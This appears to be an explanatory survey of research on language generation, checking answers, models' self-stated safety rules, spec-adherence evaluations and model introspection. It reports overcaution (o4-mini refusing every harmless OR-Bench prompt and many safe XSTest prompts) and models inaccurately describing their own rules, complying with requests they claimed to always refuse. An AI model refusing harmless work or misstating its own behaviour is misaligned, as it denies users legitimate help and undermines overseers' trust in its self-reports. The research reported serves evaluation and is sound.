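In this setting, a "language" is any infinite set of strings. An opponent secretly picks one language from a possibly infinite list that the learner knows, then reveals its strings one by one so that each eventually appears. After each reveal, the learner must produce a string that the opponent hasn't shown yet. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, all the strings it produces belong to the secret language. It never sees an invalid string, and nobody tells it whether its own strings were valid.

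Suppose the list contains the set of all integers and, for every positive integer n, the set of integers from −n upwards. If the lowest number revealed so far is −5, the secret set could start at −5, start lower or have no lowest number. Each time the learner settles on a starting point, the opponent can reveal a lower number, so the learner may never identify the set. But the learner can easily produce new valid numbers, because every positive integer belongs to every set on the list.

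Other lists have no such safe choice. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains why the learner can't simply use the first language on the list that fits the examples. If that language contains the whole secret language plus other strings, no example will ever contradict it, and the learner may keep producing invalid strings forever.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this by looking for languages that fit the examples and lie inside every earlier language on the list that also fits. After enough examples, the secret language meets this condition. Any later language that meets it must lie inside the secret one, so the learner can safely take its strings from the latest such language it has found. This works for any list of languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) points out that identifying the language, by contrast,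 is impossible for most families of languages.

However, the learner may produce only a small part of the language. In the number example, it never produces a negative number. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, recall that the original method could cover a vanishingly small share of a language. A later method guarantees at least half, which is the best possible guarantee because the opponent may reveal the other half first.

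In the number example, generating is easier than judging. After any finite number of examples, the learner can name a valid number, but it can't tell whether a number far below the lowest example is valid.

This doesn't contradict the lower limit on errors, because that limit constrains only a generator that matches its training data. In a finite version of the number example, 40% of the training data are negative numbers and the learner produces only positive ones. The classifier wrongly rejects all the valid negative numbers, which are 20% of its test. The learner gives the positive numbers a total probability of 100%, but they make up only 60% of the data, so δ is 0.4. The formula gives 2 × 0.2 − |V|/|E| − 0.4, which is below zero, so it is consistent with a learner that makes no errors.

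Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that errors will eventually stop but not how soon, while the lower limit applies to a model after a given amount of training. Ordinary language models are closer to the second case, because their training rewards them for matching the whole range of their data, including facts that appear only once or twice.

### What makes an answer easy to check

Judging is easiest when checking an answer takes much less work than finding it. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a hash function, which turns a file into a short code. Finding a file that produces a particular code can take an enormous number of attempts, but checking a proposed file takes one calculation. If the task is instead to compute the code of a given file, checking the answer takes as much work as producing it, because the calculation has to be repeated.

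In the logic task, a proposed solution can be checked against the formula one condition at a time. Suppose one of the formula's many conditions requires that g is false, f is true, or a is true. A solution that makes g true and both f and a false breaks that condition, so it can be rejected without checking the others. Approving a solution takes longer because every condition has to hold, but each one is quick to check.

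Addition is more like computing the code. In 505,579 + 900,050 = 1,505,629, one digit is wrong, but the answer doesn't look odd. To notice that the first 5 in the answer should be a 4, a validator has to add at least that column again and check for a carry from the column to its right.

How reliably models judge an answer also depends on how close the wrong answers are to the right one. Davidson and colleagues asked frontier models whether a given song had held a certain place in the American charts in a given week. The models rejected wrong songs less often when the songs had held that place in the week before or after than when they were picked at random from the top ten. A song from an adjacent week is wrong only because of the date, so a vague memory that it once held that place makes the claim look right.

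Some flaws can't be seen in the answer itself, such as an invented reference that looks just like a real one, and a validator that can't look it up has to rely on memory. Omissions are easier to find when the validator can compare the answer with a source text. Most critiques by Saunders and colleagues' models were about information missing from a summary, and the models had the full text. A model that writes a rubric from a question alone has no such text, which may be one reason models are worse at writing criteria than at applying them in that setting.

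## Safety rules that models state about themselves

A model can also state rules about its own behaviour, such as which requests it refuses. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but this training adjusts the model's parameters and doesn't produce a readable list of rules. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models for their rules on 45 categories of harmful request, then tested whether the models followed those rules.

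### From a stated rule to a score

The models were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B and o4-mini, the only reasoning model. The categories come from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of prompts that models are supposed to refuse. They range from violent crime to legal advice and religious promotion. The test has three steps:

1. The model answers five questions about a category: what it does by default, when it refuses, when it complies, whether the framing of a request matters, and what its policy is in one sentence.
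2. DeepSeek-V3.1 reads the answers and labels the rule as one of three types, or as "opaque" if it is too vague to test.
3. In new conversations that don't mention the rule, the model receives test prompts. A program compares its responses with what the rule predicts.

For a request x in the category, the three types are:

absolute: always refuse x

conditional: comply if x meets a stated condition, such as an educational purpose; otherwise refuse

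adaptive: comply if x meets a stated condition and has a suitable framing, such as fiction; otherwise refuse

The consistency score for a category is the share of scored prompts on which the model did what its rule predicts. Each model received 11,874 prompts, for a total of 47,496. Of these 11,874 prompts, 9,000 are rewordings of 450 original SORRY-Bench prompts, for example in slang, with misspellings or in another language. The others come from two benchmarks that test whether models refuse too much.

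| Model | Absolute | Conditional | Adaptive | Opaque | Overall consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 32 | 0 | 0.545 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0.294 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.245 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 9 | 3 | 13 | 0.800 |

Models often complied with requests they had said they would always refuse. In categories with an absolute rule, consistency was 0.21 for Llama, 0.26 for DeepSeek and 0.32 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.78 for o4-mini. Broken absolute rules made up 82% of the 14,072 violations. For example, DeepSeek said it refused all requests for religious proselytizing, but wrote a post promoting a religion when asked.

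The most consistent model, o4-mini, gave no usable rule for 13 of the 45 categories (29%). Mittal describes this as a failure to articulate its policies, but in the example shown, o4-mini refused to answer, saying it couldn't share that. When GPT-4o relabelled the rules as a check, it also marked 13 of o4-mini's "absolute" rules as opaque, which could raise the share without a usable rule to 58%. Mittal attributes both the consistency and the opacity to reasoning models in general, but the study tested only one such model.

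All four models had the same type of rule for only five categories (11%). Even the 71% agreement between DeepSeek and Llama is only modestly above chance. Both labelled most of their categories absolute, so they would have agreed on about 63% if each had assigned its labels at random. Their chance-corrected agreement is about 0.22.

### A score that rewards refusing

All three types of rule require the model to refuse every SORRY-Bench prompt, because Mittal assumes that none of these prompts meets a stated exception. All the violations came from SORRY-Bench. The score therefore mostly measures how often a model refuses, whatever rule it stated, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A consistency test has the same weakness if a validator can pass it by always saying "yes".

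The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused. XSTest mixes 250 safe prompts with 200 unsafe ones, and Mittal describes the OR-Bench prompts as harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Model | SORRY-Bench, original | SORRY-Bench, reworded | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 67 | 23 | 41 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 66 | 14 | 38 | 87 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56 | 19 | 36 | 30 |
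| o4-mini | 94 | 75 | 76 | 100 |

o4-mini refused every OR-Bench prompt. If all the XSTest prompts counted, it must also have refused more than half of the safe ones. Its high consistency may therefore say more about its caution than about how well it knows its own rules. Some of the refusals were not even its own, because a filter run by the hosting service blocked certain prompts before o4-mini saw them.

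GPT-4.1's second place is probably a scoring artefact. Its adaptive rules had an average consistency of 0.636 and about 113 violations, which fits ten prompts for each of the 32 categories (32 × 10 × 0.364 ≈ 116). Including the rewordings would give about 210 prompts per category and more than 2,400 violations. Only the original prompts seem to have counted for adaptive rules, while the rewordings counted for the other types. GPT-4.1 refused about 25% of all SORRY-Bench prompts, so scoring every category on all its prompts would put the model's consistency near 0.25, similar to Llama's.

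The same problem affects a comparison on copyright. Mittal attributes GPT-4.1's perfect score to its more nuanced rule, but GPT-4.1 only had to refuse ten prompts, while the other models were also tested on the rewordings.

The rewordings may also make models look less consistent than they are. A program searched for 48 refusal phrases and counted any substantial answer that contained none of them as compliance. The phrases quoted in the paper are all English, so the program may have missed refusals in other languages.

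### What a mismatch can mean

A model that breaks its stated rule may have described itself wrongly, or it may have the rule but fail to recognise which requests the rule covers. DeepSeek may also have dropped part of the rule's meaning when it reduced the rule to one of three types.

The third explanation can't account for most of the violations, because a rule with no exceptions loses little when it becomes "always refuse". Conditional and adaptive rules can lose more, since the scoring ignores what their exceptions are. GPT-4o agreed with 87% of DeepSeek's labels, but two models can label answers alike and still miss what mattered in them. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) kept the rules they studied in ordinary language because formal versions tend to blur distinctions such as "may", "should" and "must".

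Comparing original and reworded prompts gives a little evidence about the other two explanations. A reworded prompt asks for the same thing, so the rule should give the same result. If a model refuses the original but complies with the rewording, its rule correctly describes some of its behaviour, but the model fails to apply it to the rewording. This could explain much of GPT-4.1's fall from 67% to 23%, although missed refusals may account for part of it.

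If a model also complies with the originals, its self-description is more likely to be wrong. GPT-4.1 complied with all ten originals in the religious category, for example. Even here, a model might use "proselytizing" to mean pressuring people to convert, which would not include a cheerful post about a religion. Other prompts fit their category even less well. GPT-4.1's stated rule was to refuse all requests for burglary instructions, and it broke this rule by advising someone who wanted to claim part of a neighbour's yard, though few people would call that burglary.

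To separate these cases, an experimenter could show the model its own rule and a prompt, and ask whether the rule covers the prompt. If the model said yes about a prompt it had complied with, it would have recognised the case but not followed the rule. If it said no, it would be reading the category differently or failing to apply the rule. Mittal never asked the models this, so the study doesn't test them as validators.

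The questions may also have caused some of the mismatch. The model had to give concrete criteria and was told that its answers would be tested. Mittal acknowledges that this format may push models towards more absolute commitments than they would otherwise make.

### Rules written by the company

Some developers publish model specifications, which describe how they want their models to behave. Testing a model against such a specification is different from testing it against its own description of itself. Suppose a company wants its model to help with religious posts, and the model does so but claims to refuse them. The model follows the company's rule but breaks the one it stated. It could fix the inconsistency by correcting its description, whereas a model that breaks the company's rule has to change its behaviour.

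A company's rules also set out how its model should behave, rather than describing how it does behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) warns that Claude's behaviour may not always reflect its ideals. When Claude breaks one of these rules, training has fallen short of what Anthropic intended, but Claude has not necessarily said anything false about itself.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models came from those three companies and from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. For each rule, GPT-4.1 invented situations and wrote prompts for them. For a rule about being "rationally optimistic", one situation was a student who had failed an exam and wanted encouragement. A model answered each prompt, and a judge model decided whether the answer followed the rule.

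Their main measure, three-way consistency, compares a company's rules, its model's answers and the same model's verdicts on those answers:

three-way consistency = share of a model's answers that the same model judges to follow its company's rules

The idea is that a company's model should at least judge its own responses to meet the company's standards. This extends generator-validator consistency by adding a written rule that comes from neither the generator nor the validator.

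| Company | Rules | Prompts | Three-way consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 980 | 0.816 |
| OpenAI | 46 | 920 | 0.759 |
| Google | 23 | 460 | 0.64 |

The "three-way consistency gaps of up to 20%" reported in the paper's summary refer to the 17.6-percentage-point difference between Anthropic and Google, not to how often a model breaks its rules. By these verdicts, a model breaks its rules between 18% and 36% of the time.

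Those rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because Ahmed and colleagues chose the prompts to draw out both good and bad answers. They based the selection on GPT-4.1's answers, so it probably included more prompts that GPT-4.1 handles badly than a neutral selection would have. Google's rules come from a 2022 project called Sparrow, and Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it is unclear whether they still apply to Google's models.

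### How much depends on the judge

Ahmed and colleagues also had three models judge all the answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most lenient and GPT-4.1 the strictest, and both slightly favoured their own answers on their own company's rules. Most scores were within 0.05 of the three judges' average, but two judges could differ by more than 0.09 on the same model and rules. That is more than the 0.057 gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, so the order of those two is uncertain. Google's last place is more certain, because its model scored lowest even with the most lenient judge.

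The models' verdicts are not necessarily right. Ahmed and colleagues had three people rate 60 answers, and Cohen's kappa averaged only about 0.14 between a person and a model and about 0.07 between two people. They attribute the low values to the fact that most answers complied, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. Still, the comparison gives little reason to trust either the people's or the models' verdicts.

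One rule tells the assistant to help prevent imminent harm but to give only generic safety advice. When a user asked how to perform CPR on a friend who had lost consciousness by a pool, all three judges marked detailed instructions as violations. They applied the rule correctly but missed its purpose. Ahmed and colleagues blame the rule's wording, since the instructions could have saved the friend. A low score can therefore come from a badly worded rule as well as from a bad answer or a wrong verdict.

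Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, found a larger effect from the choice of judge. They turned published rules into four kinds of prompts, from a direct request to one that pressed the model to break the rule, and had models from three companies grade some of the same answers. One model's compliance score varied by as much as 0.22 between judges, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Judges may therefore be more useful for comparing models than for measuring how often a particular model complies.

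### Different rules are different exams

SpecEval's main comparison tests each company's models against that company's own rules, and some companies' rules are easier to follow. Rhodes and Singer tested for this by comparing scores on OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's Constitution, including scores for models from companies that had written neither document. These models scored 8 to 12 points higher on the Constitution. OpenAI's GPT-4o also scored 12 points higher on the Constitution. After an adjustment for difficulty, neither GPT-4o nor the two Claude models showed a clear advantage on their own company's rules.

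The difference in absolute compliance was still large. On rules that its own company words as strict requirements, GPT-4o failed 36% of the prompts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 failed none and a Claude Sonnet model 3%. On OpenAI's strict rules, the Claude models failed about 19%, roughly half GPT-4o's rate. (Rhodes and Singer also report that GPT-4o broke 70.7% of these rules, but this counts a rule as broken if the model failed any of its four prompts.)

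GPT-4o came out in 2024, long before the version of the Model Spec used in the test. The newer GPT-5.5 did better on a shorter version of the test, failing 32% of the prompts on strict rules, compared with 42% for GPT-4o and 22% to 23% for the Claude models.

Some of these failures may come from how Rhodes and Singer turned the rules into prompts. They found that their extraction tended to drop qualifications, so a prompt could test a stricter rule than the company wrote. They also left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content. Models usually follow those rules most reliably, so leaving them out probably lowered the scores too. Rhodes and Singer describe their study as the first, as far as they know, to measure frontier models against their own companies' specifications, but SpecEval had done this a year earlier.

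### OpenAI's own evaluation

OpenAI has also measured how well its models follow the Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 prompts covering 225 specific requirements. For instance, a developer tells the model to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. The model should write one because the developer's instruction has priority.

GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7. The compliance rates were 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 82% for GPT-5 Instant, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, 84% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

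The model with the highest score was also the grader, so its 89% is a three-way consistency score in SpecEval's sense. Its lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking is only about 12 prompts, which a slight preference for its own answers could explain. But Guo and Wolfe gave their grader more help than Ahmed and colleagues did. Each prompt came with a short rubric explaining what compliance means in that situation. As with other grading criteria, grading is easier for a model when someone has already worked out what to look for. The researchers tested the rubrics on sample answers that people had labelled, and reviewed disagreements by hand.

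Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute rates too seriously, because their prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such situations occur. Their prompts are also mostly simple, everyday requests, whereas a quarter of Rhodes and Singer's prompts pressed the model to break a rule. This pressure lowered GPT-4o's compliance score by 0.21 compared with direct requests, but made no real difference to the Claude models.

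### Rules that contradict each other

A model can't follow all of its company's rules if they conflict. Xie and colleagues searched the August 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec for such conflicts. They had Claude Opus 5 compare related rules. To report a conflict, it had to describe a concrete situation, explain why no answer would satisfy both rules, and show that nothing else in the document resolved the problem. It reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them.

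In one of the five conflicts between rules, a developer's software asks for only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One rule says to return the translation without comment, and another says to point out false premises. Whatever the model does, a judge that checks one rule at a time could mark the answer as a violation. Five conflicts among 405 rules are too few to explain compliance rates of 72% to 89%, but a test of behaviour alone would attribute the resulting violations to the model.

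The model was much less accurate when it didn't have to justify its reports in this way. The reviewers confirmed only three of the 221 conflicts it then reported. They dismissed most of the others after considering exceptions and examples elsewhere in the document.

Chan argues that developers should regularly report how well their models follow their specifications, but warns that the figures may be hard to interpret. A difference between 95% and 98% might not mean anything, and a low score may only show that a behaviour is hard to train. Pressure to report high scores could also lead companies to write vaguer rules or leave out the ones their models are likely to break.

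## Models describing and predicting their own classifications

When a model breaks a safety rule it has stated, nobody can be sure which rule it was following. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) avoided this problem in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* by choosing the rules themselves. They taught models to classify text by a simple rule and then asked them to state the rule.

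### Rules a model follows but cannot state

The ArticulateRules dataset has 29 kinds of rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit". Each input is a string of five words or digits. The model sees labelled examples, then labels a new input true or false.

Ordinary strings don't show which rule a model follows. If every word is in lower case, a model that looks for "dog" in any form gives the same labels as one that looks only for lower-case "dog". Sherburn and colleagues therefore altered the strings in 15 ways. For the rule "starts with the word 'bush'", they replaced "bush" with "shrub". For "repeats the word 'frog'", they wrote the second "frog" as "fro g". A model that still labels such strings correctly is probably using the intended rule, although no test can rule out every alternative. For example, a model that looks for either "lizard" or the invented word "zyrpluk"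 would pass a test of the rule "contains the word 'lizard'" if "zyrpluk" never appeared in the strings.

GPT-3 needed extra training to follow the rules. After training on ordinary strings, it labelled them perfectly for ten rules, so the researchers continued with those ten rules. After training on altered strings as well, it labelled more than 90% of both kinds correctly for all ten rules.

The researchers also trained GPT-3 without one kind of alteration and then tested it on that kind, repeating this for each of the three kinds that had caused the most errors. GPT-3 still reached 90% accuracy on all ten rules when the left-out alteration was planted instructions, but on only six when it was extra spaces and three when it was Markdown formatting. So for some rules, GPT-3 may have learned something slightly different from what the researchers intended.

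When asked to state the rules, GPT-3 got none of the ten right. The researchers then tested it on each rule after training it on correct explanations of the others. It still scored 0% on seven rules and more than 15% on only one. An unexpected rule counted as correct if it described the model's behaviour, so GPT-3 did not fail just because it had learned a different rule.

GPT-3 applied rules that it could not state, the reverse of the MiniSCAN result, where GPT-4 wrote good grammars but applied them badly. After training, though, GPT-3 could pick the right rule over a wrong one more often than chance for nine of the ten.

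In a separate test without extra training, GPT-4 stated the rule correctly 72% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-3. The test used the three rules that each model followed best. But the prompt contained 64 labelled examples, so GPT-4 could have inferred the rule from them, as it would for any outside data. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish this from a model examining its own reasoning.

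### Editing an input to change the verdict

A model can also explain its classifications by describing what would have changed them. If it predicts that a patient has a high risk of heart disease, a doctor might ask what blood pressure would have led it to predict a low risk. Researchers call the model's answer a self-generated counterfactual explanation.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on such explanations. The models judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each case had only two to four features, so the researchers could collect a model's verdict on every combination in separate prompts. They then asked the model to edit a case to change its verdict, and looked up its verdict on the edited version.

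An edit is valid if the verdict changes. It is minimal if no smaller edit would have changed it. The researchers measured the size of an edit as

distance = average over all features of (change in the feature / range of the feature)

excess distance = distance of the edit − distance of the smallest valid edit

Suppose a model judges that a house with 3,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors costs less than $1.5 million. Its other judgments show that the smallest edit that would change this answer is enlarging the house to 4,500 square feet. The dataset runs from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so the distance is (1,500 / 9,500) / 4, or about 0.04. The table compares three edits the model might propose.

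| Edited house | Distance | Verdict in a separate prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 square feet, otherwise the same | 0.01 | Below $1.5 million | Not valid |
| 4,500 square feet, otherwise the same | 0.04 | Above $1.5 million | Valid and minimal |
| 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors | 0.64 | Above $1.5 million | Valid, with an excess distance of 0.60 |

The test resembles those in which a model writes an example and then judges it, but here the model's own classification is the correct answer by definition. If an edit fails, the model has mispredicted its own classification, whether or not it is right about house prices.

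The next table gives results for house prices. The models were first asked for any edit that would change their verdict, then for the smallest such edit. Excess distance is calculated only for valid edits.

| Model | Any edit: valid | Excess distance | Smallest edit: valid | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 100% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.38 | 19% | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.37 | 18% | 0.07 |
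| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 78% | 0.30 | 21% | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.41 | 10% | 0.01 |

When any edit was allowed, the models usually succeeded by making large changes. To make a house count as expensive, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. This gives little information about o3's threshold for "expensive", since almost anyone would expect the largest house to qualify.

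When the models had to make the smallest edit, they usually made one that was too small. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the best result on any of the three datasets, with 67% valid edits on the income dataset. On average, the models found a minimal edit 15% of the time. The scores don't measure how far the failed edits fell short, so some may have missed by a single step.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations: that the models' verdicts were unstable, and that the models couldn't apply the distance formula. Llama's verdicts on incomes were mostly stable, and 91% of its failed edits also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Some models had trouble with the distance formula, but o3 always picked the closest of four houses when tested on it.

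The models may not have tried to predict their own verdicts. The researchers read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's chains of reasoning about house prices and found no explicit attempt to predict how it would judge the edited house. It often wrote as if another model would judge the house. The researchers then told it to consider at least five edits and predict its own verdict on each. It did so, but the share of valid edits rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the valid edits became slightly larger. This experiment covered one model and one dataset, so newer models might benefit more from these instructions.

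### What would count as self-knowledge

People normally know whether they are hungry without watching their own behaviour. Philosophers call this privileged access. The corresponding test for a language model is whether it predicts its own behaviour better than an equally informed outside model does. The comparison is needed because a correct prediction doesn't show self-knowledge if an outsider could have made it too.

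Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, turned this into an experiment. They trained one model, M1, on facts about its own behaviour, and trained another, M2, on the same number of facts about M1. Both then had to predict M1's behaviour on new kinds of task:

self-prediction advantage = M1's accuracy in predicting M1 − M2's accuracy in predicting M1

For example, a prompt might start a sentence about the summits of a mountain and ask for the second letter of the word M1 would write next. If M1 would continue with "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

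Llama 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was correct 49.4% of the time about itself, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. More training examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

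Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude, with no questions about GPT-4o itself in the training data. GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, so it was not just repeating facts it had memorised.

They suggest that a model might silently work out its answer and then read off the second letter. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. It would also make the ability less useful, because anyone who wants to know a model's short answer can ask for it.

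The advantage disappeared when the models predicted whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change Llama's answer, a question closer to explaining a decision. Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 76.5%.

### A model is most similar to itself

The outside models in Binder and colleagues' study were quite different from the models they were predicting. A model might predict itself well only because it resembles itself, in which case a near-copy would predict it about as well. Song and colleagues included such near-copies in their study of grammar, which found that models' answers often don't match their own probabilities. Some of their models differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

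A model's answers about which of two sentences is better matched a near-copy's probabilities about as well as its own. If models have privileged access, their answers should match their own probabilities better. The correlation within a single model never exceeded 0.25. Once the researchers accounted for how similar the models were, a model's answers matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected.

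In a second experiment, the researchers asked models which of two words better continued a text. Some texts were nonsense or random words, so the models could not agree on these merely because they all knew the right answer. Again, the researchers found no special advantage for a model's own probabilities.

These results don't refute those of Binder and colleagues, whose models also predicted themselves poorly before training. Song and colleagues did no training and acknowledge that larger or closed models might behave differently. But their results show that beating an unrelated model is weak evidence of privileged access. A fairer test would train a near-copy of M1 on the same facts about M1.

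### Traits and criteria learned in training

Models can sometimes describe behaviour they learned only from examples. According to Song and colleagues, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code, and the models then made statements such as "The code I write is insecure". *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes a similar result for models trained to make risky decisions.

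This is a useful kind of self-description, because a developer could learn about an unwanted trait by asking the model. But it may not require privileged access, since an outside model that saw the same training examples might also conclude that the code was insecure. Song and colleagues suggest that the models could have relied on associations in their original training data between insecure code and statements about writing it.

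An experiment with arbitrary criteria is harder to explain in this way, because models can't guess random criteria from general knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports that Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, and that the models later reported those weights accurately. Sherburn and colleagues got the opposite result with GPT-3, so the inability to state learned criteria doesn't extend to all language models. Plunkett and colleagues' models might still have stored facts about themselves during training and recalled them later, without observing how they made each choice.

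### Do a model's own explanations help more?

The strongest recent evidence for self-knowledge comes from explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions about health, business and ethics. A model answered a question and explained its answer. Other models then predicted how it would answer a similar question, with and without seeing the explanation. The measure is

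gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors that the explanation removes, so an increase in accuracy from 80% to 84% is a gain of 20%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains between 11% and 37%.

The researchers tested for privileged access by replacing each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. They used the three best models from each family.

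| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were consistently better, but another model's explanation provided about 90% of the benefit. The outside models also had less information than the standard test requires, because they received one answer and had no training on the other model's behaviour. An outside model with more information, or one more similar to the model being explained, might close the remaining gap.

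In some explanations, the model stated a principle that it then broke. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, saying it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the men and women changed places, it swerved. Across models, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

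### Predicting the effect of a change to the prompt

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) compared models with better-informed outsiders and found that the models were no better at predicting their own behaviour. The researchers collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary conversations and tested what caused it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program that picks a random number, giving the range as 2–9 instead of 2–11 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

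They then trained models to predict whether such a change would affect their behaviour. Before this training, the models gave the same answer almost every time. On one test, which asked whether a user's stated opinion had influenced the model's judgment, Qwen3-8B always answered yes and Qwen3.5-397B always answered no, so both had a Youden's J of 0. After training, Qwen3-8B correctly identified 82% of the cases in which the opinion had mattered and wrongly reported an influence in 9% of the others, for a J of 0.73.

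To test for privileged access, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 24,000 examples of their own behaviour, and trained each on the same amount of data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The models had learned to predict their own behaviour, but apparently from information that another model could use equally well.

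Belinda Li and colleagues had found an advantage with the same two models in a narrower test of whether a hint in the prompt changed the answer. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. The effect may be fragile, or a model may need more data before it can use privileged information on such varied questions. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) offers some support for the second possibility, reporting that models in Li's study learned to explain themselves from much less data than they needed to explain another model.

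### Access to internal states

Even if a model predicted its own classifications better than outsiders could, this would not show that it observes its own reasoning. A model that silently answers a question and reads off the second letter of its answer has information that others lack, but it gets that information by doing the task. Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in a stronger sense also requires the model to represent something about its own internal states, for example that it guessed an answer.

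Singh and colleagues found that some apparent successes don't require privileged access. In one earlier experiment, researchers sorted sentences into two groups by a model's internal activity, and the model learned to predict the groups from examples. Simple classifiers could predict the groups equally well from the words alone. When Singh and colleagues based the groups on arbitrary labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell close to that of always choosing the larger group.

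Something similar happens when a model reports its temperature, the setting that controls how random its token sampling is. In an experiment from *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a model told to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, whatever the setting. Another model could infer the temperature from the same text just as accurately.

However, models seem to have some internal signal of whether they wrote a text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models read their own and each other's answers. Each model was most certain about the next token when the answer was its own. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

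Llama-3.1-70B could also report when researchers had written the start of its answer. When it was asked to name a food of its choice and the researchers had started its answer with "Haggis is", it often identified those words as not its own. It seemed to compare them with the answer it had planned. It stopped reporting the insertion when the researchers replaced its stored information about the question with stored information from a request to describe haggis.

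This report did not depend on the internal signal of surprise that affects the model's certainty. The model seems to use one process to continue its own text and another to answer a question about that text, just as small models seem to use separate processes to add numbers and to check sums.
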